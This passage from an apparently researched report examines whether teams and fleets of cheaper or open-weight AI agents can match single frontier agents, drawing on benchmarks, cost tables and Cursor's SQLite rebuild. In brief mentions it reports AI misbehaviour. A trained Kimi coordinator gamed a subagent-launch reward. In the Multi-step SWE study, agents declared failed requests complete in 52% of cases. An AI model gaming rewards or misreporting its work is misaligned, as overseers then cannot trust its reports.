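Part of this difference between generations may already be out of date. AISI reported in March 2026 that, until recently, extra budget rarely changed the results on hacking tasks, because models lost track of their work and recovered badly from failures. But models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The best open-weight models of late 2026 have probably caught up with the closed models of November 2025 on many tasks, so they may be able to use large budgets too. McFadyen and colleagues didn't test any open-weight models.

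The older closed models are reasonable stand-ins for lagging open-weight models in how far they trail the frontier. Claude Opus 4.6 came nine months after Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5.4 came seven months after GPT-5, close to the six-to-eight-month lag estimated for open-weight models on unfamiliar work. But a lagging model from another company may have different strengths from an old Claude or GPT, especially if its developers trained it to do well on public benchmarks.

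The study also matched budgets in tokens rather than money, so it did not account for a lagging model's lower price per token. All the runs used one simple harness, and a better one could raise the scores, perhaps more for some models than for others. The FrontierMath results are the least reliable because they rest on 12 public problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

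### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that used the whole budget with ten separate runs that each got a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the full budgets, the ten runs did better on average on every main benchmark. Success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench Hard, where success meant scoring above the median. The gains were only 3 points each on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, and 6 points on TerminalBench.

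The last three benchmarks involve work in a computer environment, where each run needs many tokens before it makes progress. Ten short runs began to outperform one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23–30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Below these totals, it would be better to use the whole budget for one run. Users are also least likely to have a reliable way to pick the correct run on the two benchmarks with the largest gains.

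Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. GPT-6 Astra also did better with one long run on all six Infrathon tasks. So while longer runs can widen the gap between generations, parallel runs seem to narrow it, at least in coverage. A fleet of older models should use its budget differently from a single frontier agent, so a test that gives both one long run puts the fleet at a disadvantage.

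Snell and colleagues had already found that the best way to split the budget depends on how hard the problem is. On easy maths problems, their model did best when it spent the whole budget revising one answer, since its first try was usually close. On harder ones, a mixture of fresh attempts and revisions worked better because the first approach was more likely to be wrong. Revision also turned about 38% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones, so the system had to choose among all the versions instead of just taking the last one.

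Starting afresh also gives a natural yardstick for a long run. Suppose two users sample from the same model on a task with a numerical score, and each keeps their best result. If one makes a attempts and the other makes b, the first wins with probability

a / (a + b)

because the best of all the attempts is equally likely to be any of them. Someone who makes twice as many attempts therefore wins two times out of three. Jones noticed that Hex programs followed nearly the same rule, with twice the computing winning about two-thirds of the games. An agent that learns from its earlier attempts ought to beat this rule, since its later attempts should be better than its first.

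In 2026, researchers used this measure on a two-week programming contest from 2022, in which entrants draw rectangles on a grid of dots to score as high as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each had five 24-hour runs and could see the score of every submission. Both improved quickly in the first few hours, but by the end of the day they were improving more slowly than repeated sampling would predict, even though a single run could use up to 100 million tokens. The best human entrants started more slowly, kept improving for days, and finished well ahead.

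Restarting these agents after some hours would probably have worked better on such a task than letting them continue. That favours fleets over single long runs, but it is little evidence on how weak models compare with strong ones, since the experiment covered one contest and two strong agents. If anything, it suggests that in mid-2026 even strong agents were not yet gaining much from a second day of work.

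### Cheap models against one attempt by Claude Opus 5.5

McFadyen and colleagues didn't compare costs, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did, using newer models, in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* They gave five cheap models extra computing on 350 tasks and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5, which got one attempt. The cheap models could use up to two or four times the tokens of a single attempt, including the tokens used to choose among answers.

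DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best of the five overall. The table gives its single-attempt results, its best result with extra computing, and the average cost per task.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one attempt | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, best with extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 95% ($0.10) | 77% ($0.05) | 87% ($0.18) |
| Competitive programming | 93% ($0.03) | 99% ($0.01) | 99% ($0.03) |
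| Workflows across several apps | 93% ($0.10) | 49% ($0.02) | 51% ($0.02) |
| Terminal tasks | 43% ($1.93) | 10% ($0.31) | 10% ($0.36) |

On programming, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5 and about as good even without the extra computing, since a missing software library caused most of Opus's failures. On maths, retries closed about half the gap between the models. They cost more than a single attempt by Opus at DeepSeek's peak prices, but slightly less at its off-peak prices, which are about half as high.

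Extra computing hardly helped on the longer agent tasks, but Yang and colleagues did not test retries there. Because an agent's actions in these tasks change its environment, they had the model draft several plans, pick one and carry out only that one. In another version, the model reviewed its own work every two steps, which lowered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score on workflows from 49% to 34%.

A user who can reset the environment can also retry a task with the cheaper model. One attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 on a terminal task costs as much as six by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Nobody ran the six attempts, but if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the same 10% chance of solving every task on each attempt, six attempts would solve 47% of the tasks, slightly more than the 43% that Claude Opus 5.5 solved. The true figure would be lower because some tasks are much harder than others, and the 10% is a rough estimate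 based on only 30 tasks.

Some of the gains depended on small details of the harness. On programming tasks, Yang and colleagues had each cheap model write three programs and choose one. Scores fell by an average of 8.6 points compared with a single attempt, mainly because the choosing step often returned nothing. Submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Choosing the program that passed the most examples printed with the problem raised the gain to 6.8 points and didn't require a model to judge the programs. This method picked a correct program in 453 of the 457 cases where at least one of the three was correct.

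## Experiments on teams of agents and the limits of coordination

In most of the fleets described so far, every agent attempts the whole job and the user keeps one result. A team instead divides the job among its agents and combines their results. Dividing the job matters most on tasks well beyond a weak agent's time horizon, where attempts at the whole job mostly fail.

Splitting a job doesn't by itself make success more likely. In the half-life model, an agent with a 12.5-hour horizon completes a 27-hour task 22% of the time. If nine agents each take a three-hour piece, each piece succeeds 85% of the time, but the chance that all nine succeed is still 22%. As with single steps, the benefit comes from checking and retrying. A reliable check and a second try for each failed piece raise the chance of completing the whole job to 81%. This assumes that someone can divide the job into pieces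 that fit together and that joining them takes no extra work.

### The limit on speed

The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster several processors can finish a fixed job. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to happen in sequence, s processors speed it up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 20 of those hours have to happen in sequence. A hundred agents can finish the other 80 hours of work in 0.8 hours, so the job takes 20.8 hours, a 4.8-fold speed-up. Ten agents would give a 3.6-fold speed-up, and no number of agents can give more than a 5-fold speed-up.

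In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether Amdahl's law describes teams of language models. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 small programming tasks, such as writing the functions of a maths library. In the most parallel version, 18 of the tasks were independent; in the mixed version, ten formed a chain; and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. All the agents in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

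With five agents, the law allows speed-ups of at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 on the three versions. When the experimenters assigned the tasks in advance, the teams sped up most on the first version and least on the third. On the first, which is the most parallel, Claude teams came close to the limit of 3.6, and teams of the other two models fell short of it.

Teams that chose their own tasks did much worse than teams with assigned tasks. Their median speed-up was 0.88 rather than 1.36, so the typical self-organising team was slower than a single agent. Their median number of failed tests was 19 rather than 4. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote finished work, or started on functions before the code they relied on existed. Merge conflicts were also a problem in a much larger software project at Cursor, a maker of programming tools.

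Theory also predicts that self-organising teams lose less time to slow members, because faster agents can pick up unfinished tasks. This held too, but the saving was only about a second per round.

Even with assigned tasks, teams working on the most serial version used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. Messages add to token use, especially in large teams. If every agent can write to every other, 100 agents have 4,950 links between them, whereas connecting each agent to a coordinator takes only 100.

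Mieczkowski and colleagues gave the agents a list of tasks and their dependencies, which someone would have to work out in a real project. Amdahl's law also predicts only speed, not whether a team will complete a job that its members could not complete alone.

### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google, is the largest controlled comparison of success rates. It covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total token budget. Some teams had a coordinator that assigned work and checked the results, and in some of these the agents also messaged one another. In other teams, the agents debated or worked separately.

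The table compares the average success of one agent with that of a team with a coordinator.

| Benchmark | Type of work | One agent | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 35% | 63% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 63% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | 52% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% |
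| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% |

Teams of agents that debated scored about 3 points higher than a single agent on web research and office tasks. No team structure helped on PlanCraft or SWE-bench Verified. Averaged across all benchmarks and structures, using a team had almost no effect.

Judging by the agents' logs, the results may have differed so much because financial research was easier to divide among agents than PlanCraft was. In financial research, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the item. Teams assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting was necessary, and used much of their budget on messages.

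That budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, while AISI's tests allowed millions. Dividing so few tokens among several agents leaves each with little to reason with, and someone with cheap tokens could give a team far more. The study therefore measures how efficiently teams use a fixed budget, and they may do much better with a larger one.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of separate agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures, based on the agents' logs, measure the extra work that errors caused, not the number of wrong answers. The separate agents' overall failure rate was 63%, about 1.2 times the single agent's 53%. This wasn't a fair test of retries, because the system joined the agents' answers together without voting or choosing among them. A coordinator did reduce one type of error. Agents left out information they had already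 established in 8% of cases with a coordinator, compared with 16–25% for a single agent.

The study also concludes that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If that were right, lagging models would have more to gain from teams than stronger ones. But the statistical term that measures this effect is no longer significant once the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related. What remains is mainly the finding that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better. Terminal-Bench is a counterexample to a simple 45% rule, since single agents scored well below that level and adding a coordinator still made results worse.

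Adding more agents also eventually stopped helping. Teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and coordinated teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, though total token use kept rising with team size.

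### Building whole programs

Software projects are large enough to divide among agents, but the parts have to work together. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked agents to build whole programs from specifications and scored them on hidden tests. On one of the two benchmarks, ProgramBench, the agent could also run the original program and compare its output with that of its own version. The main agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex, either worked alone or could start up to 20 subagents, which each took a piece of the work and reported back.

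| Set-up | NL2Repo, 30 tasks | ProgramBench, 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.7% ($3.02) | 76.2% ($5.69) |
| With subagents running the same model | 70.6% ($11.56) | 77.4% ($18.32) |
| With subagents running a cheaper model | 65.3% ($5.12) | 74.0% ($6.08) |

The cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, costs roughly a twentieth as much per token, but giving it part of the work lowered the score and raised the total cost compared with letting the main agent work alone. Part of the lower score may be because the Luna subagents were set to use less reasoning than the Sol subagents.

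Two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, also gained a few points on ProgramBench from subagents running the same model, but the results are noisy. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from a single task.

Subagents helped more on hard tasks. On 16 of them, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average by 8.8 points and its cost by 275%. Lyu and colleagues found that the single agent tended to stop as soon as its own checks passed, even when many hidden tests still failed. When they added a one-sentence instruction to explore the original program thoroughly before writing any code, the single agent's average rose by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. A few tasks account for much of this improvement, though. The median gain was 1.3 points from the instruction and 4.9 from subagents, so the instruction helped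 much less on a typical task.

These results also directly test whether a team of older agents can replace one newer agent. On the 16 hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents scored 65%, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74% alone. At the same price per token, the older model's team cost about $22 per task and the newer agent about $7. Working in a team improved the older model's performance, but not enough to match the newer model. Cheaper tokens for the older model would have reduced the difference in cost but not in score.

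In another experiment, agents had to keep working for hours after they would normally have stopped. Single agents slowed down as their conversations grew, and sped up again when restarted with an empty conversation. At equal cost, the team ended clearly ahead of the single agent on a program for viewing differences between files, about even on a tool that compresses web-page styles, and behind on a compiler.

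In one compiler run, the main agent added an error check that rejected a string followed by a line break, which many valid programs contain. The 27 tests it then ran all used one-line programs, so it never noticed the mistake. When another team built an interpreter for the Lua programming language, the main agent wrote the core and gave each standard library to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to a part of the core that no agent had provided, and the finished program failed dozens of tests that a single agent's version passed.

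### A classification of team failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known classification of such failures. MAST divides 14 types of failure into three groups: badly specified tasks or roles, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The missing Lua interface fits the second group, and the one-line compiler tests fit the third.

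The classification is based on more than 1,600 records of seven team systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Those systems used models from around the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current teams. The categories remain more useful, since Lyu and colleagues saw similar problems with much newer models. A user can reduce failures of the first kind by writing better instructions. Better tests can catch more failures of the third kind, but someone has to think of the right tests.

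### Teams trained to cooperate

Most of these experiments used models that developers may not have trained for teamwork. In 2025, teams of agents relied on handwritten instructions that fixed the agents' roles and sometimes their number. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will instead train models to decide for themselves when to start other agents, how to divide the work and how to settle conflicts, just as training has replaced earlier prompting tricks.

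Epoch AI also argues that the benefits are already large. Anthropic's Claude Research, in which one agent directs others, scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's own research test. Dividing the work also gives each agent a shorter history to keep track of, and lets the team use more tokens productively than one agent could. Claude Research used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent, so some of its advantage probably came from the extra tokens. Epoch AI acknowledges that large gains require tasks whose parts share little context, but believes most economically relevant work can be divided this way. Coding is its main example, but the later results on building whole programs suggest smaller gains there than it expected.

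Moonshot soon released an open-weight model trained for this kind of work. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes training a coordinator by reinforcement learning while leaving its subagents unchanged, because it would otherwise be hard to tell whether the plan or a subagent's work caused a failure.

When only the final result was rewarded, the coordinator could end up doing all the work itself, so the developers added a reward for starting subagents. But the coordinator could collect that reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the developers also rewarded subtasks that the subagents finished. They gradually removed both extra rewards during training, until only the final result counted.

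The training also limited how long the team could take, measured in steps. When several subagents worked in parallel, only the longest-running one counted toward this limit, so splitting up the work saved time only if it shortened the longest piece.

On searches for many separate pieces of information, the trained team raised Kimi K2.5's score from 72.8% to 79.0%. The score combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The team also finished up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. By Amdahl's law, that speed-up is possible only if at most 22% of the work has to happen in sequence. According to Moonshot's page for Kimi, the model can direct up to 100 subagents, and its successor, Kimi K2.6, up to 300. These teams are much larger than those that stopped improving at five or seven agents, but the searches are easy to divide and the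 subagents don't need to talk to one another.

The results show that an open-weight model can work better as a team than alone. They don't show that the team can replace a frontier agent, because the comparison is with a single Kimi K2.5 agent.

*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) comes closer to testing that. On 233 tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, a planner with five workers succeeded 46.4% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the best single agent, which used more than twice as many tokens. The workers ran ByteDance's Seed-1.8, which alone scored 18.5 percentage points lower than the team. On file searches, the team succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is good evidence that several weaker agents can replace a stronger one on work that splits easily, though the planner may have contributed abilities that the workers lacked.

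Small models can learn to divide work too. *ParaAgent* (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters to run tool calls in parallel only when none needed another's result. The model did better on average than 17 other systems, some of which used GPT-4.1. Running calls in parallel without regard to these dependencies was no better than running them one at a time.

### Whether directing a team needs a stronger model

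A team of lagging agents needs one of them to plan the work, choose who does it and combine the results. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different models do this. Each model directed subagents from the same pool on 400 problems of eight types, including downloading sets of files, finding the causes of software failures and writing long surveys. The directing model could not use tools or solve the problems itself.

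| Director | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | 40.4 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 40.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B (open-weight) | 25.2 |

The quality of the director matters a good deal, even when the workers are the same. The best open-weight models were close to Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 10 points behind GPT-5.4. Models were generally worst at combining the subagents' results, and weaker directors struggled with this most.

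Kimi K2.5's low score is surprising because it was trained as a coordinator. It kept more subagents running at once than any other director, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer. Perhaps Kimi K2.5's training carries over poorly to unfamiliar subagents and tools. Gao and colleagues also had the pool's models vote, without a director, on four types of problem. The vote averaged 24.6 on these, compared with 21.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 29.4 for Qwen3.5-397B as directors.

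Kim and colleagues found that the workers' ability can matter more than the coordinator's. In web research, for all three companies' models, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers. This finding fits the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol with cheaper subagents. But a web search is easy to plan, so the finding doesn't show that a weak model could plan a large software project.

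Some models may not divide work even when they should. When Lyu and colleagues let several models start subagents in Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 did so on hard tasks, but Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never did on the two hard tasks they tried.

Written advice can partly make up for a weak director. Gao and colleagues collected notes from GPT-5.4's runs about how to organise each type of task and which subagents were good at what. Giving these notes to four other directors improved 14 of 16 results. On four types of problem, Qwen3.5-397B's average rose from 29.4 to 33.5, more than halfway to the 36.4 that GPT-5.4 had scored without the notes. The notes also raised GPT-5.4's average to 40.4, so its lead over Qwen stayed at about 7 points. They came from runs on the same benchmark, so they may be less useful on new work.

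## Large software projects with expensive planners and cheap workers

Weak models are poor at directing other agents, so one compromise is to have a frontier model direct the team and cheap models do everything else. Cursor tried this in July 2026. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that its fleets of agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust.

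The agents worked from SQLite's 835-page manual, without internet access. Cursor withheld the source code, the test suites and any working copy of SQLite. It graded the results with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The score is the share the new database answers correctly. Cursor didn't tell the agents about the suite, and its staff checked each run for cheating.

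### Four combinations of models

A planner splits the goal into pieces, and other planners can split those pieces further. Workers carry out the smallest pieces. No agent both plans and writes code. Lin thinks this division helps mainly because a single agent on a large job has to remember both the overall goal and the current detail, and it tends to forget one of them.

Cursor tested four combinations of planner and worker models. GPT-5.5 filled both roles in the first, and Grok 4.5 filled both in the second. Claude Opus 4.8 planned in the third and Claude Fable 5 in the fourth, with Composer 2.5, Cursor's own cheap model, as the worker in both. After four hours the four runs scored between 73% and 85%, and all of them later reached 100%.

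The costs differed much more. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists them, along with two extra runs that used Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 alone. Cursor graded those two runs only informally.

| Models | Cost |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 in both roles | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $2,234 |
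| Opus 4.8 alone | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 alone | $20,057 |

The two Opus rows give the clearest comparison, since the planner is the same. Using Composer 2.5 for the workers cut the cost by 74%.

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most. In the cheapest run, they used the vast majority of the tokens but cost only $411, while the Opus planner cost the remaining $928. The workers in the GPT-5.5 run cost $9,373.

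Judging by The Decoder's figures, most of this gap between the workers' bills came from how much text the agents read and wrote, although The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to the price per token. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the cheapest run used 2.6 billion. GPT-5.5 cost 7.9 times as much overall but used 5.7 times as many tokens, so its average cost per token was only about 1.4 times as high. Lin describes a single run of each combination under each harness, so some of the difference in tokens may be due to chance.

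Using a more expensive planner didn't reduce the cost of the workers. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used far fewer tokens for planning, so its planning cost slightly less. Its workers, however, used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers and cost more than $1,300. The Fable 5 combination did start fast, passing about two-thirds of the test suite in the first hour.

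### The same model in two harnesses

Cursor also ran each combination with an older version of its harness, which had done poorly on the same task before. After four hours, results with the older harness ranged from 11% to 77%. The difference between the two versions was largest with Grok 4.5, whose run on the older harness Cursor paused in under two hours.

Most of the trouble came from merge conflicts, which occur when agents make changes to the same code that the software can't combine automatically.

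| Grok 4.5 in both roles | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old run saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, but in much of that activity agents were undoing or repeating one another's work. The old run's 54 packages included three separate packages for SQL, the database query language, because planners had unknowingly designed the same component more than once.

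Cursor made several changes to prevent this:

- Planners now make the design decisions themselves, and must not let two branches of the project decide the same question.
- Agents record decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision links to its document, and the compiler checks the link. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents.
- A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. Workers had tended to overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own.
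- When a worker reports that a file has grown too large, the system blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up.
- Agents may break core code if they leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, which leads other agents to the comment.
- Several reviewers check the work, each with different information or a different model.

Cursor also replaced Git, the usual software for tracking changes to code, with its own system, which can handle about 1,000 saved changes per second. It introduced this and the other changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. Lin suspects the reviews helped a lot.

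After four hours, the best and worst combinations were 66 points apart with the old harness and 12 points apart with the new one, so a bad harness can make models look more different than they are. It can also waste effort without lowering the final score. With Fable 5 planning, both harnesses eventually produced a database that passed every test, but the old harness's version had 64,305 lines of engine code and the new one's had 9,908.

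A harness is ordinary software, so people who run open-weight models could build something similar. But the harness may need adjusting for each model, and a stronger model doesn't necessarily do better in it. Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.5, but the newer model went into runaway spirals that Cursor had no time to fix.

### Why cheap workers were enough

Composer 2.5 is cheap but was close to the frontier. The Decoder puts its benchmark results on par with those of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 cost Cursor eight times as much as Composer 2.5.

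Composer 2.5 is built on an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as was its predecessor, Composer 2, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Moonshot publicly confirmed the connection when Composer 2 came out, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of code and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its harness. That extra training accounted for 85% of the model's total computing, according to handyai's *Model Drop* (2026).

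Composer 2.5 therefore shows that a well-funded company can train an open-weight model into a very good coding worker. It is poor evidence about what someone could do with the weights as Moonshot released them. Cursor offers the finished model only through its own products, so it can still cut off a customer who misuses it.

The task also suited a fleet unusually well. The manual specified nearly everything the database should do, and new products rarely have such a complete specification. Rust's compiler catches many mistakes immediately. SQLite's source code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training, even though they couldn't look it up.

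*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) had up to 1,024 GPT-5.6 Sol agents rebuild the document converter pandoc in six hours without its source code. Their version passed 55% of the tests, compared with 34% for one agent. The time limit and harness also differed from Cursor's, so the manual doesn't explain the whole gap between this result and Cursor's 100%.

A perfect score doesn't mean that the fleets produced a replacement for SQLite. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) points out that sqllogictest checks the answers to queries but not crash recovery, heavy simultaneous use or the interface that other programs rely on. The one codebase that Cursor published has no such interface for C programs and can't safely coordinate separate programs that open the same database. That codebase comes from the run with Opus 4.8 alone, so outsiders can't inspect what the cheap workers wrote.

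Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Composer 2.5 and software for running fleets of agents. SpaceX has bought Cursor, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. Three of the four combinations therefore used a model that Cursor sells or counts as its own, while the expensive one used a competitor's. Cursor measured all the scores and costs itself.

### Which jobs to give a weak model

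In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tried a cheap planner and compared different jobs for the cheap model, which Cursor didn't do. Their agents rebuilt the 200 programs in ProgramBench and could run each original but not read its code. GPT-5.6 Sol led the team, and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna helped with one stage of the work.

Luna helped when it explored how the original program behaved before Sol wrote any code. This gave the team 47.5% of the improvement that an all-Sol team had over a single Sol agent, for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna wrote the code instead, the team scored lower than Sol alone and cost more, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

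The two studies use "planning" differently, so this result conflicts with Cursor's less than it appears to. Samway and colleagues' planning workers mostly gathered information, and Sol still made the decisions. In Cursor's experiment, the manual had already supplied most of that information, so the cheap models were left to write well-described code. Similarly, when Samway and colleagues used a smaller benchmark that gives agents the outline of the code, writing code became the most useful stage to delegate. Composer 2.5 may also be better at programming than Luna.

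Adding workers didn't make up for a weaker lead. When GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model in the family, led a team of Luna workers, the team scored 10.3% below Sol working alone.

On shorter tasks, the planner can matter less than the executor, the model that carries out the plan. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) tested many pairs of planner and executor. On MedAgentBench, whose tasks rely heavily on tools, Claude Opus 4.6 as executor scored 87–93% whichever model planned. On FinanceBench, the best pair was two Chinese models, MiniMax-M2.7 as planner and GLM-5.1 as executor. It scored 53.3%, although several pairs were too close to rank with confidence. So a team without a frontier model can be competitive on some work, but these tasks are much smaller than building a database.

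### A small model as an assistant

*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) took the division of labour further by using models small enough to run on a user's own hardware. GPT-6.1 Sol led every task and wrote the final code. Its subagents searched the code, read files, reproduced bugs and ran tests. These subagents were either Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on one workstation graphics card, or MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop.

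The table shows the results on 50 long coding tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE.

| Set-up | Tasks solved | Cost of GPT-6.1 Sol per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 29 | $2.11 |
| With Qwen3.8-27B | 29 | $0.70 |
| With MiniCPM5-2B | 30 | $0.71 |

The frontier model's bill fell to a third with no loss in tasks solved. Paying a hosting company to run Qwen3.8-27B would add about ten cents per task. The main drawback was that the typical task took 38 minutes with Qwen3.8-27B instead of 25.

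Much of the saving came from better instructions. Gu and Lin told GPT-6.1 Sol to delegate investigation and testing, make the code changes itself and take as few steps as possible. These instructions cut the total cost, including the subagents', to 60% of the original even when the subagents also ran GPT-6.1 Sol. Without them, the team with MiniCPM5-2B solved only 22 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, which already does less of this routine work, saved only about 31%.

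Working alone on 30 DeepSWE tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved five and MiniCPM5-2B solved none. Gu and Lin conclude that a small model "cannot replace" a frontier model. The large saving is therefore evidence that much of a frontier agent's work is easy, but whether it finishes the task still depends on the rest.

This arrangement lets someone who already has access to a frontier model do about three times as much with it, but it doesn't help someone without access. A fleet must use open-weight models in every role to be outside the control of the company that hosts the lead model or planner.

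### Large projects without a frontier model

No published project on the scale of Cursor's seems to have used only unmodified open-weight models. Honest users have little reason to try, since the frontier planner in Cursor's cheapest run cost less than $1,000.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an earlier project that shows what happened with successive models. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. After two weeks and nearly $20,000, their compiler could build Linux, though on ordinary PCs it needed an existing compiler, GCC, for one part of the job.

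Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. Opus 4.5, released less than three months before Opus 4.6, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. This suggests that a short lag can decide whether a project succeeds. But Carlini gives no team sizes or budgets for the earlier attempts, so a larger fleet of Opus 4.5 agents might have got further.

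The project had no planner, and for most of it the agents didn't need one, because each could pick a different failing test. This stopped working when they tried to compile Linux. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of Linux and the new compiler compile only a random selection of files, so that different agents found different bugs. A person had to think of this solution, and it required a working compiler to compare against.

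The closest examples of a large project with an open-weight model come from Moonshot. On its Kimi site, the company says that Kimi K3 built a complete compiler for programs that run on graphics cards, and that it designed a chip for running a tiny AI model in a single 48-hour session. These are a developer's showcase examples, and they don't test whether a fleet could do what one Kimi K3 agent can't.

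*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) provides a more systematic comparison, though with single agents. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 large programming requests, such as extending a database engine through successive releases. The agent has two to four hours for each request and always builds on its own earlier code. To solve a task, it has to complete every request perfectly.

| Model | One attempt, average | At least one success in four | Individual requests completed |
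|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 15.9% | 35.8% |

The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and with four attempts it came close to one attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. But most of its successes were in speeding up existing code or moving it to newer software. The other 38 tasks require new features or new versions of a standard, which is closer to rebuilding SQLite. On those, DeepSeek succeeded in 3 of 152 attempts and Opus in 16 of 152. DeepSeek therefore solved at most three of the 38 tasks (8%) even with four attempts at each, while Opus solved 10.5% in an average single attempt. All the tasks come from public projects, so models may also have memorized some of the solutions.

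As with shorter tasks, a fleet would probably do better to check and retry each request than to repeat whole chains. Across all nine models that Zeng and colleagues tested, agents completed 70% of requests after completing the previous one, but only 14% after failing it. The agents can't be relied on to do the checking themselves, because in 52% of the failed requests they reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem.

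## Security tests of cheap and open-weight models

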